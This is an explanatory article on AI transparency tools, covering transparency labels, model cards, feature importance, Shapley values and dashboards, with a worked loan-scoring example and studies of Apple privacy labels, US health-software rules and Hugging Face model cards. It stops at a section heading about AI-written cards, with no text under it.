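# Transparency tools for AI systems: what labels, model cards, feature importance, Shapley values and dashboards reveal

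## What can be disclosed about an AI system, and who needs it

An AI system is transparent when the people with a stake in it receive relevant information about it, such as what it is for, what data went into it, how often it goes wrong, and why it produced a certain output. This is close to the definition in ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard that sorts what an organisation might disclose into four levels: the social and environmental context, the system, the model inside the system, and the datasets. Its headings include labour practices, ruled-out uses, computing costs and the provenance of the data, and no single reader needs all of this information.

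*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tools for supplying such information: software that computes an explanation of what a model does, and structured documents that people write for readers who had no part in building the system.

Labels and cards are written disclosures. A *transparency label* is a short standardised mark, rating or list of facts for people who will not read a report. One of the simplest is a notice that a chatbot is a machine, which EU law has required since August 2026, according to the European Commission. A *model card* is a structured document in which the developer states a model's intended use, test results and limits. General-purpose models often come with a much longer document of this kind, called a *system card*. Other disclosures are computed. They include *feature importance*, a number for how much a model relies on one input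 across a whole dataset, and *Shapley values*, which divide the gap between one prediction and a reference prediction among the inputs. An *explainer dashboard* is an interactive screen that combines performance figures, feature importance, explanations of single cases and controls for trying out different inputs.

### A loan model small enough to check

A *model* is a rule that turns facts about a case, called *features*, into an output, called a *prediction* even when it doesn't look like a forecast, as with a credit score. In modern AI, a computer usually finds the rule by adjusting the rule's numbers until it fits a collection of past cases, the *training data*. To turn a prediction into a decision, someone has to pick a *threshold*, the score at which the decision changes from no to yes. In lending, the bank can pick the threshold, so two banks can buy the same model and refuse different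 people.

Suppose a bank collects three yes-or-no features about each loan applicant, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- H: the applicant has a high income.
- P: the applicant lives in an affluent postcode.
- D: the applicant has no missed payments.

Each is true of half the applicants. H and P agree for 90% of them, because most people with high incomes live in affluent areas and most people without do not. D is independent of both, so an applicant's income and postcode give no hint of the payment record. The model is

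score = 20 + 40H + 30D

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. The average score is 55. Eight kinds of applicant are possible:

| H | P | D | Share of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 22.5% | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 22.5% | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 22.5% | 90 |

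One applicant has neither a high income (H = 0) nor an affluent postcode (P = 0), but has a clean payment record (D = 1). The applicant's score is 50, and the bank refuses the loan.

Real credit models have more features than this one, and often can't be written as a one-line formula. With a model this small, anyone can check an explanation against the formula. The formula has no term for postcode, so postcode has no effect on anyone's score. Yet someone who saw only scores and postcodes would find the high scores clustered in affluent areas, and could easily conclude that the bank scores people by address.

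A *global explanation* of such a model describes its behaviour over many cases, for instance that a high income adds more to a score than a clean payment record does. A *local explanation* describes one prediction, for instance that this applicant got 30 points for a clean record and none for income. Even specialists can find the distinction hard to apply. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) lists SHAP, a family of methods and a software package for computing Shapley values, under global methods in one passage and under local ones in another. SHAP can fit both categories because it explains one prediction at a time, but analysts often average many of its results to describe the whole model.

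### Five questions

People ask many kinds of questions about AI systems, and transparency tools answer only some of them. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. They started with a list of question types covering the training data, the output, the system's performance, how it works overall, why it gave a certain result, why it did not give another, and what would happen if the inputs changed. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the list. Of the other 46, 22 were too specific to one product to generalise. These figures overstate the fit a little, because Liao and colleagues had based most of the list on what existing methods could already answer.

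For the five tools, five questions are enough.

*What is the system, and what is it for?* The developer has to write down the answer, because analyzing the loan formula can't show whether the developer meant it for mortgages or for credit cards.

Showing how well an AI system works, and for whom, requires test results, preferably reported separately for different groups of people. Labels, model cards and dashboards can present these results.

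*What does it rely on in general?* Feature importance is the usual tool.

*Why did it give this output?* Here Shapley values come in, along with other local methods.

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Dashboards let the reader search for such a change by hand, using what *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) calls what-if explanations.

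People most often confuse the last two questions. When Liao and colleagues matched methods to questions, they listed local feature importance as an answer only to "why". For "why not" and "how to be that" (how to get the other result), they pointed mainly to counterfactual methods. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) also distinguishes between those two. Someone surprised by a loan refusal may only want to know what set them apart from the people who got loans, while someone who plans to reapply needs changes that are small or that they can make. "Your income is not high" is a fair reply to the first person, but whether it helps the second depends on their job prospects, which the model has no information about.

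### Who is asking, and what they have to decide

| Reader | Decision | What would help, in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model is ready, and what to fix | Which features drive the scores, and where the errors are |
| Buyer | Whether the system suits its own purpose and customers | What the developer built it for, and on whom they tested it |
| Professional user | Whether to go along with this score, and what to tell the customer | Why this applicant scored 50, and how reliable such scores are |
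| Auditor or regulator | Whether the system complies with the rules | Error rates by group, and whether postcode plays a part |
| Person affected | Whether to accept the refusal, contest it, or change something and reapply | The grounds for the refusal, any wrong data, and what would reverse it |
| General public | Whether to use or put up with such systems | That a model is involved, for what purpose, and who answers for it |

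Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow a test from financial reporting for deciding what to disclose to whom. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably influence the intended reader's decision. By that test, the missing postcode term is material to a regulator who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood, but of little use to the refused applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next year.

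Readers also differ in what they know. Dhar and colleagues rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field where the system is used, while bankers and doctors are rated low on the first and high on the second. Auditors are rated in the middle on both. Patients and customers are rated low on both, so the people with the most to lose from a single decision have the least knowledge to draw on. Dhar and colleagues recommend local explanations for patients, customers and professional users, and global explanations for developers and auditors. This is a sound first division, though an auditor investigating a complaint also needs the local explanation.

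Job titles are only a rough guide to what people need to know about an AI system. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes readers by their knowledge, their goals and the task in hand. Interviews by Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, support this. The head of AI at a bank told them that staff who deal with customers want explanations both to justify a refusal to the customer and, because they have an interest in granting more loans, to find something they can act on to change the decision.

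The information people find useful also depends on the stakes. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 end-users, builders and policymakers of generative AI and asked them to pick the three most useful kinds of information in different scenarios. Among end-users, 12% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for when the task was low-stakes, compared with 44% when the question was about health.

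European law entitles some of these readers to information. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains that the law calls the developer a *provider* and an organisation that uses the system under its own authority a *deployer*. From December 2027, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a first group of high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets the person affected ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a consumer organisation that had pressed for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough to let people challenge the decision.

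In practice, transparency tools have served developers far better than other readers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that local explanations were used mainly by engineers and data scientists, to check models before release, and that organisations seldom showed them to the people the models affected. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations and found that explanation was rarely a priority, even for internal use. The second finding may not apply to lending, because banks face legal pressures that newspapers do not.

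### Disclosed, understood, useful

The ISO/IEC definition requires that stakeholders receive information, but not that they understand it or make better decisions with it. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) proposed a model of how explanation is supposed to serve people's goals. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) reduces this model to two steps: information helps a person understand, and understanding helps them reach their goal. Either step can fail, because a person may not understand the information, or may understand it and still not reach their goal.

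Disclosure can fail because readers are given more than they can absorb. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses American home loans as a warning. Federal rules for these loans involve some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers, obscure the risks and so do little to curb predatory lending. Disclosure can also fail because it omits what readers need. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who give managers a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model, although the list does not show what the managers want to know, which is what would happen if they intervened.

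Readers may also not understand the features themselves. According to the literature reviewed in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), people want to know what a feature means and how it was measured. In the loan example, applicants can't tell what "high income" means until the bank discloses the threshold and whether it counted overtime. *Information That Matters* (2024) makes a useful distinction between knowledge, which is stored information, and understanding, which involves connecting and applying that information. An applicant who can repeat that income counted against them has knowledge, but working out whether a second job would have changed the decision takes understanding.

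Information that reaches people may still not help them act. Shen and colleagues point out that if every good model was trained on much the same scrape of the internet, a customer who objects to that data has no alternative. An experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, summarised by Hong and colleagues, suggested that showing people how a model works can even make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Disclosures also need to be true, which outsiders often cannot check. California, for example, requires broad statistics about training data, which Shen and colleagues judge too general for anyone to verify from the finished model alone.

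The survey by Smith and colleagues shows that information about AI systems often fails to reach end-users. It found that 76% of builders knew of model cards, compared with 32% of end-users, and that 53% of builders thought current transparency practice met their needs very well, compared with 28% of end-users. Some of this gap concerns information that is already available. For example, 80% of builders said privacy information was available for the generative AI tools they used, compared with 66% of end-users. Smith and colleagues attribute this difference to builders knowing where to look. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether any independent audits were available.

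## Transparency labels

Transparency labels have the same short format for every product, which limits their uses. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine-learning systems, notes that a non-technical page may suit the average consumer but gives policymakers and advocacy groups too little information for an audit.

Labels on AI systems come in four kinds. A seal shows that a system passed a test. A graded rating places it on a scale, a list of facts resembles the panel on a food packet, and a notice lets people know that AI made what they are looking at. In the loan example they might look like this:

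| Kind | Example | What the reader learns | What the reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | "Passed credit-fairness audit" | The model met a standard when the auditors tested it | By how much, and whether it would pass in another use |
| Graded rating | "Overall: B" | Roughly how the model did on the rater's scale | What went into the grade, and who bears the errors |
| List of facts | "Purpose: personal loans. Data: income, missed payments" | Several separate facts | How much each fact matters, and anything not on the list |
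| Notice | "AI wrote this letter" | Where the letter came from | Whether the letter is right, and why the bank refused the loan |

A seal is evidence about the use that auditors tested, but customers can easily mistake it for proof that the model is safe in every use. Suppose auditors test the loan model at the bank's threshold of 60, where half of all applicants get a loan, and award it a seal. A second bank buys the model and sets its threshold at 50. With the same applicants, it lends to 75%, and the extra 25% are people without high incomes whom the model refused in the auditors' test. Both banks can display the seal, although the auditors tested the model only at the first bank's threshold.

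A single grade combines results that matter to different people. A model with few errors but poor privacy can get the same B as one with many errors but good privacy.

A list presents facts separately, but readers can still draw false conclusions from true facts. The bank collects applicants' postcodes but doesn't use them in the score. It still lends to 90% of applicants from affluent postcodes and to 10% of the others, because high incomes and affluent postcodes usually go together. If the bank lists all the data it collects, readers may infer that living outside an affluent area lowers their score. If it lists only the data that affects the score, postcode is left out, and readers may infer that applicants from all areas do equally well. To prevent the second error, the list would also need to show approval rates by area.

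### The food-label argument

People who want labels on AI often point to food. The California Attorney General (2026), for example, wrote that a federally required list of facts about medical AI functions like a nutrition label. Behind the comparison is an argument with four premises:

1. The facts come in common units, such as grams of sugar per 100 grams.
2. Somebody other than the maker checks them.
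3. Readers can compare one product with another.
4. Readers have a choice, so they can buy something else.

If all four hold, shoppers can avoid the worse products, and makers have a reason to improve them.

Facts about AI systems are harder to put into common units than facts about food. A jar of jam contains the same amount of sugar for every buyer, but an AI system's error rate varies with the people it scores and the threshold chosen, so a percentage on a label may be right for one bank and wrong for another. Some facts do have common units, such as the electricity a system uses or the number of past cases in its training data. But a buyer also needs to know the system's intended use and known risks, which have to be described in words and can't be ranked like grams of sugar.

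AI labels are also harder to check than food labels. A food inspector can buy the jam and test it without the maker's help, but outsiders can't check California's training-data disclosures from the finished model alone. Phone apps provide good evidence of what happens when developers fill in labels and nobody checks them.

### Apple's privacy labels

In December 2020 Apple began requiring privacy labels for apps in its App Store. The developer states which of 32 kinds of data the app collects, such as email addresses or precise location, and for which of six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. Data counts as "collected" only if it leaves the device and the developer or a partner can access it for an extended period. Apple says it has not verified the answers.

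Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, compared the labels with what the apps did. They gathered 366,685 apps, which were too many to run. So they singled out apps that use sensitive iPhone functions and apps whose labels disagree with their own privacy policies, and drew a sample of 6,332 from these groups. Their software operated the apps automatically, recorded the data that left the phone, and inferred what each transmission was for. It then looked for three kinds of mismatch:

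- *Neglect*: the app sends a kind of data that is missing from the label.
- *Contrary disclosure*: the label includes a purpose that the data does not serve, and omits one that it does.
- *Inadequate disclosure*: every purpose on the label is correct, but others are missing.

Xiao and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 3,423 (67%) of the 5,102 apps they tested in full. Neglect appeared in 3,281 apps, contrary disclosure in 1,628 and inadequate disclosure in 677, and many apps had more than one of these problems. The sample leaned towards suspect apps, so the 67% does not estimate the share for the whole App Store. The neglect figure is more reliable than the other two because the researchers could see data leaving the phone but had to infer its purpose. The figures leave out labels that overstate what an app does, because a developer who lists too many purposes passes the check.

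Newer apps have the same problem. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) describes a test of 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, of which 247 sent data during the test. Of these, 188 had at least one mismatch between their behaviour and their disclosures. The researchers compared the apps with three kinds of disclosure document, and privacy labels accounted for the most mismatches, 1,785 in all.

Developers can get a label wrong without meaning to deceive anyone. They are responsible for all the code in their apps, including code from advertising and analytics firms, but typically do not know what this third-party code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined the advice that 18 such firms give developers on filling in the label, and found it incomplete, wrong or vague in 14 cases. The analytics firm Flurry, for example, collected precise location from 76 apps, but its advice did not tell developers to declare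 location. A bank that had to write the label for a scoring model it had bought would depend on its supplier in the same way.

Developers also have a motive to leave things out. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) summarises research that found demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data. It also cites a study of 1,759 apps that found at least one tracker library, ready-made code for following users, in 80% of the apps that claimed to collect no data. Such code makes the claim hard to believe, though it does not prove that the app sent anything.

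In 2021, Apple added the App Privacy Report, which shows users how the apps on their own phone behave and does not rely on what developers report. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) examines this tool. An equivalent for AI would require access to the system. For example, someone with only a refusal letter can't run the loan model with a different postcode to see that the score stays the same.

### Who can compare, and who can choose

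The fall in demand for apps with sensitive disclosures suggests that labels can influence people who are able to compare and choose. A shared format helps them, but it is not enough for AI, because two vendors' error rates are comparable only if both tested on similar people and counted the same things as errors.

Labels help buyers and the general public do a first sorting of products, but they are of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision. A bank can reject one scoring model and buy another, and a consumer who dislikes one chatbot can usually try a different one. The applicant with a score of 50 never chose the model, and nothing on a label refers to that applicant's case.

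### Notices on AI-made content

The EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) notes that such rules are usually justified as a way to prevent deception. But a label shows only where the content came from, not whether it is accurate. An AI-generated picture of a real event may give a fair impression of it, and a person can write a false article without AI.

A label's wording affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which participants correctly associated "AI Generated" with content made by AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A platform that puts either of those words on a harmless picture therefore implies that the person who posted it meant to deceive.

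Labels have modest effects on what people believe. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a random sample of British adults saw an article, half with an AI label and half without. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

An American experiment found that authorship labels had no significant effect on how persuasive a message was. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The two experiments are compatible, because people can doubt a text's accuracy a little and still find its argument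 convincing. They also used different texts and populations. Together they give little reason to expect a notice to protect people from AI-written propaganda.

When only some items carry a credibility warning, the others also seem more credible, according to research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). This *implied truth effect* persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. The paper also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

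People may also assume that content without a notice is human-made, especially if they like it. *Beauty Is Human* found that, without labels, people tended to credit art they liked to human artists, whatever its real source. The data cannot show whether liking a picture led people to think a human had made it or the other way round.

A missing notice is weaker evidence that content is human-made when more of the content is AI-made or when less of the AI-made content carries a notice. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 pictures, AI made 500 of them, and 80% of those 500 carry a notice. Of the 600 pictures without a notice, 100, or one in six, are AI-made. If AI made 900 of the 1,000 and 80% of those still carry a notice, 280 pictures have none, and 180 of them, nearly two-thirds, are AI-made. In the second case, a visitor who assumes that pictures without a notice are human-made will be wrong most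 of the time.

### A federal label for American health software

Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required a list of facts about AI tools in hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls HTI-1 the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

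HTI-1 requires developers of certified software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists what these facts cover: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data behind it, its performance, and how the developer will maintain it. Officials and journalists call the list both a "model card" and a "nutrition label". It has fixed headings, like a label, but it is long for a label and includes test results, as model cards do.

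The list is only partly suited to comparing products. According to Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability*, the software is allowed to show that no information is available for certain facts. Two compliant tools can therefore give a hospital little to compare.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the requirement as part of a deregulatory rule, HTI-5. The agency argued that no public evidence showed the disclosures had improved patient care, for instance by driving out deficient or untested algorithms (Healthcare Dive, 2025). This argument was weak because the requirement had been in force for less than a year. Healthcare provider groups replied that removing it would weaken trust in clinical AI (Healthcare Dive, 2025).

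ONC dropped much of the rest of its proposal but still removed the AI disclosure requirement. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule also removed developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the listed facts up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC published HTI-5 on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. The HTI-1 requirement remains in force until then.

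According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified its final decision on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. But many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review. Some commenters on the proposal also objected that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety, not clinicians. This is a good objection, because a purchasing committee may need the disclosures only once, before it signs a contract, so how often doctors open them during care is poor evidence of their value.

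Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a large hospital group will presumably find this easier than a small clinic. They would also have to keep their own records of how a tool performs in use. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from Medicare's trial of AI-assisted decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised this to 84%, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public learned how often human review changed the result only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the trial's records.

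## Model cards

Short labels have no room for detailed test results, so they cannot show whether an AI system works equally well for everyone. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page document containing these results. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the idea at a conference in January 2019.

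Model cards were a response to failures discovered only after products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face, and her research with colleagues showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had little chance of finding this out beforehand, because developers published little about how their models performed.

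### The nine sections

The proposed card has nine sections. The last column shows what each might contain for the loan model.

| Section | What it covers | In a card for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Version 1, a formula that adds points |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Personal loans, not mortgages |
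| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect the results | Age, sex, neighbourhood |
| Metrics | Which error rates, why these, and at what threshold | Share of borrowers who default, at a threshold of 60 |
| Evaluation data | The cases used for testing, and why the developer chose them | Last year's borrowers at one bank |
| Training data | The cases the model learned from | Older loans, by age and sex of the borrower |
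| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Default rates for younger men, older women and so on |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken against them | Postcode is not in the formula, but approval rates differ by area |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice | Nobody under 21 was in the test |

When developers need to keep their training data confidential, Mitchell and colleagues ask only for basic facts about it, such as how the cases divide between groups.

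"Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes several uses for the cards. Developers could compare models, companies could decide which to adopt, policymakers could see how a system might fail, and people affected by a model could pursue remedies. Cards are poorly suited to the last use because they give error rates for groups but don't explain individual decisions. A rejected applicant might learn from a card that approval rates differ sharply by area, which could support a complaint about the model, but the card wouldn't show what counted against them.

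### Why averages mislead

The central demand of the proposal is *disaggregated evaluation*, which means giving test results separately for groups or conditions instead of as one average.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 people. It is right for 828 of the 900 people in the larger group (92%) and 72 of the 100 in the smaller one (72%), so its overall accuracy is 90%. Someone in the smaller group who relied on that figure would expect a 10% error rate, but the rate for their group is 28%. If the model were right for only 50 people in the smaller group, overall accuracy would fall only slightly, to 87.8%.

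Mitchell and colleagues also ask for *intersectional* results, which cover combinations of groups. They illustrate the need with a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But General Motors hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory, so Black women had no chance of a job in either place. Test results can hide the same pattern. Here a model has been right for the following shares of four equally large groups:

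| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Women | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Both sexes | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A card with separate results for men, women, younger people and older people would show 85% accuracy for each group. Only results for combinations of gender and age show that the model makes five times as many errors for older men and younger women as for everyone else.

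Finer groups contain fewer people, which makes their results less certain. If a test includes 20 older women and the model is right for 14 of them, the card will show 70%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 46% to 88%. The model could be worse than a coin toss for older women, or nearly as good as the 90% headline figure. With 1,400 correct out of 2,000, the card would also show 70%, but the interval would run only from 68% to 72%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want intervals next to the results where possible, because without them readers may trust or condemn a model based on a handful of cases.

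### A card for a smile detector

To show how a card works, Mitchell and colleagues wrote one for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They trained and tested the model on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. The card lists the model's intended uses, which include finding smiling photos in an album and describing pictures to blind people. It rules out judging emotions, because the people who labelled the pictures recorded visible smiles, not feelings.

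The card gives four error rates by gender, by age and by both together:

- *False positive rate*: the share of unsmiling people whom the model marks as smiling.
- *False negative rate*: the share of smiling people whom it marks as not smiling.
- *False discovery rate*: the share of its "smiling" results that are wrong.
- *False omission rate*: the share of its "not smiling" results that are wrong.

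The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men the model marked as smiling were not smiling. Men overall had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed their smiles more often. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse audience and that training it on more pictures of older men could help.

The model may be worse at reading older men's faces, but the first result could also arise because fewer of them were smiling, since a false discovery rate depends on how many people in a group are smiling. Suppose a detector is equally good at reading every group, wrongly marking 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling and missing 10% of smiling ones. Among 100 people of whom 50 are smiling, it reports 50 smiles and 5 of them are wrong, a false discovery rate of 10%. Among 100 people of whom 20 are smiling, it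 reports 26 smiles and 8 are wrong, a rate of 31%. This is a good reason to list all four rates, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, because a reader can then check whether the false positive rate is higher too.

The card discloses what could not be measured with the CelebA dataset. The dataset had no labels for race or skin type, although earlier research had found that face software makes more errors on some skin types. It classed people only as male or female and as young or old, based on how they looked to the annotators. It also lacked details of cameras and lighting. Readers who see no bad result for dark skin on such a card could easily conclude that there is no problem, even though nobody tested for one.

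The data used to test a model can also differ from the data it is later used on. Celebrities are often photographed by professionals, so the detector may do worse on ordinary phone pictures. A loan model that works well for one bank's customers may fail at a bank with younger ones. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so of the four error rates, they can directly measure only the false discovery rate, the share of approved borrowers who default. A refused applicant would be more interested in the false omission rate, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

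### What developers fill in

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, has done much to spread model cards. It displays each model's description file under the heading "Model card" and offers guidance on writing one. However, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues noted in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023) that the site did not check the cards' content.

The fullest picture of these cards dates from October 2022, when the site had 74,970 models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, reported that 44.2% of them had cards, although their count of 32,111 cards works out at 42.8%. Models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used software to look for keywords that marked each section, and found that developers wrote far more about how they had built a model than about where it failed:

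| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The evaluation sections that did include results tended to report averages over the whole test set, a practice that the 2019 proposal was meant to change.

Bhat and colleagues read 132 model documents by hand, 102 of them model cards, and found similar gaps. Only 32% of the documents covered uses to avoid, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support their remarks on ethics. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model. Leaving out that data is not enough to prevent bias, as the loan model's approval rates by area show. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images was much better. It warned that the model might fail on objects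 smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, in dark lighting, or when something hid more than 20% of the object. A buyer can check its own cameras' images for these conditions.

Developers might write better cards if good cards attracted users. Liang and colleagues tested this by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They compared the change in weekly downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. In a batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0%, with no significant change in the comparison group. The cards had no visible effect in an earlier batch of 26, where downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group.

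Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is unconvincing because the three weeks after the later batch also included Thanksgiving. The experiment included too few models to show whether cards raise downloads. Even a clear rise would not show that people had chosen more suitable models.

### The audits of 2025 and 2026

Popular models now almost always have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498. It found safety-specific information for 376 of the 500 models (75.2%), but much of this information consisted of disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no explanation of how anyone had tested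 for it.

Such a warning applies to practically every language model, so although it looks candid, it doesn't help a buyer choose one. A lay reader may mistake it for a sign that the model is unusually dangerous, or for evidence that the developer has investigated the danger. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most-downloaded models.

Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, the number of downloads had almost no relation to how much safety and governance information the documentation contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google tended to include more of this information than the makers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models. The earlier finding that the top 100 models had fuller cards than average does not contradict the result on downloads, because the average in 2022 included tens of thousands of obscure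 models.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% included the model's architecture and some evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, often superficially. Another study found that only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section in 2022, but it used a different sample and method, so the gap does not measure progress. Mamirov and colleagues also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model, so readers comparing two cards may first have to work out which sections correspond.

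Demands on developers have grown. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) listed 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from published AI ethics guidelines, and checked ten cards for them. Five cards from a set that earlier researchers had praised together met 13 of the requirements, and five cards for trending models met 11. None of the ten included an explanation of how users could interpret the model's predictions, and they contained almost nothing on fairness. Ten cards are too few for a general estimate, but including the praised ones should have made the result look better than usual.

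Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the 2019 proposal in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They selected 48 long, detailed cards from the most popular models and used a language model to sort the contents under Mitchell and colleagues' headings. Forty-four of the cards had nothing to put under intersectional results. Some of these omissions are understandable, because many of the models generate text or images rather than classify people. Still, a language model can work worse for speakers of one dialect than another, and a buyer would want to know that.

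Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may see cards as a way to market a model's capabilities. Nothing in the format prevents this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its writer. They thought it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental, and also recommended outside audits.

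### Cards that no longer match the model

An accurate card can become wrong when the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues showed this with a second example, a card for Perspective API's model for detecting toxic comments. They tested the model on artificial sentences, swapping one identity term for another. The first version did badly on several terms, especially "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". Its developers had made the results much more even by the fifth version, so the first version's results would have misled anyone using the fifth.

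Updates can also make a model worse in some respect, and an old card then makes the model look better than it is. Mamirov and colleagues report that developers rarely update their documentation after major changes. Readers should therefore check that a card describes the version in use before relying on it. Even then, the card's error rates may not apply, because error rates also change when a bank moves its threshold.

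Bhat and colleagues tried to address this with DocML, a tool that displays the card's sections beside the code while data scientists work on a model. In a lab study, DocML encouraged the 16 participants to think more about ethics and to manage the quality of their documentation, but a lab study cannot show whether they would keep doing so for years.

### Letting AI write the card

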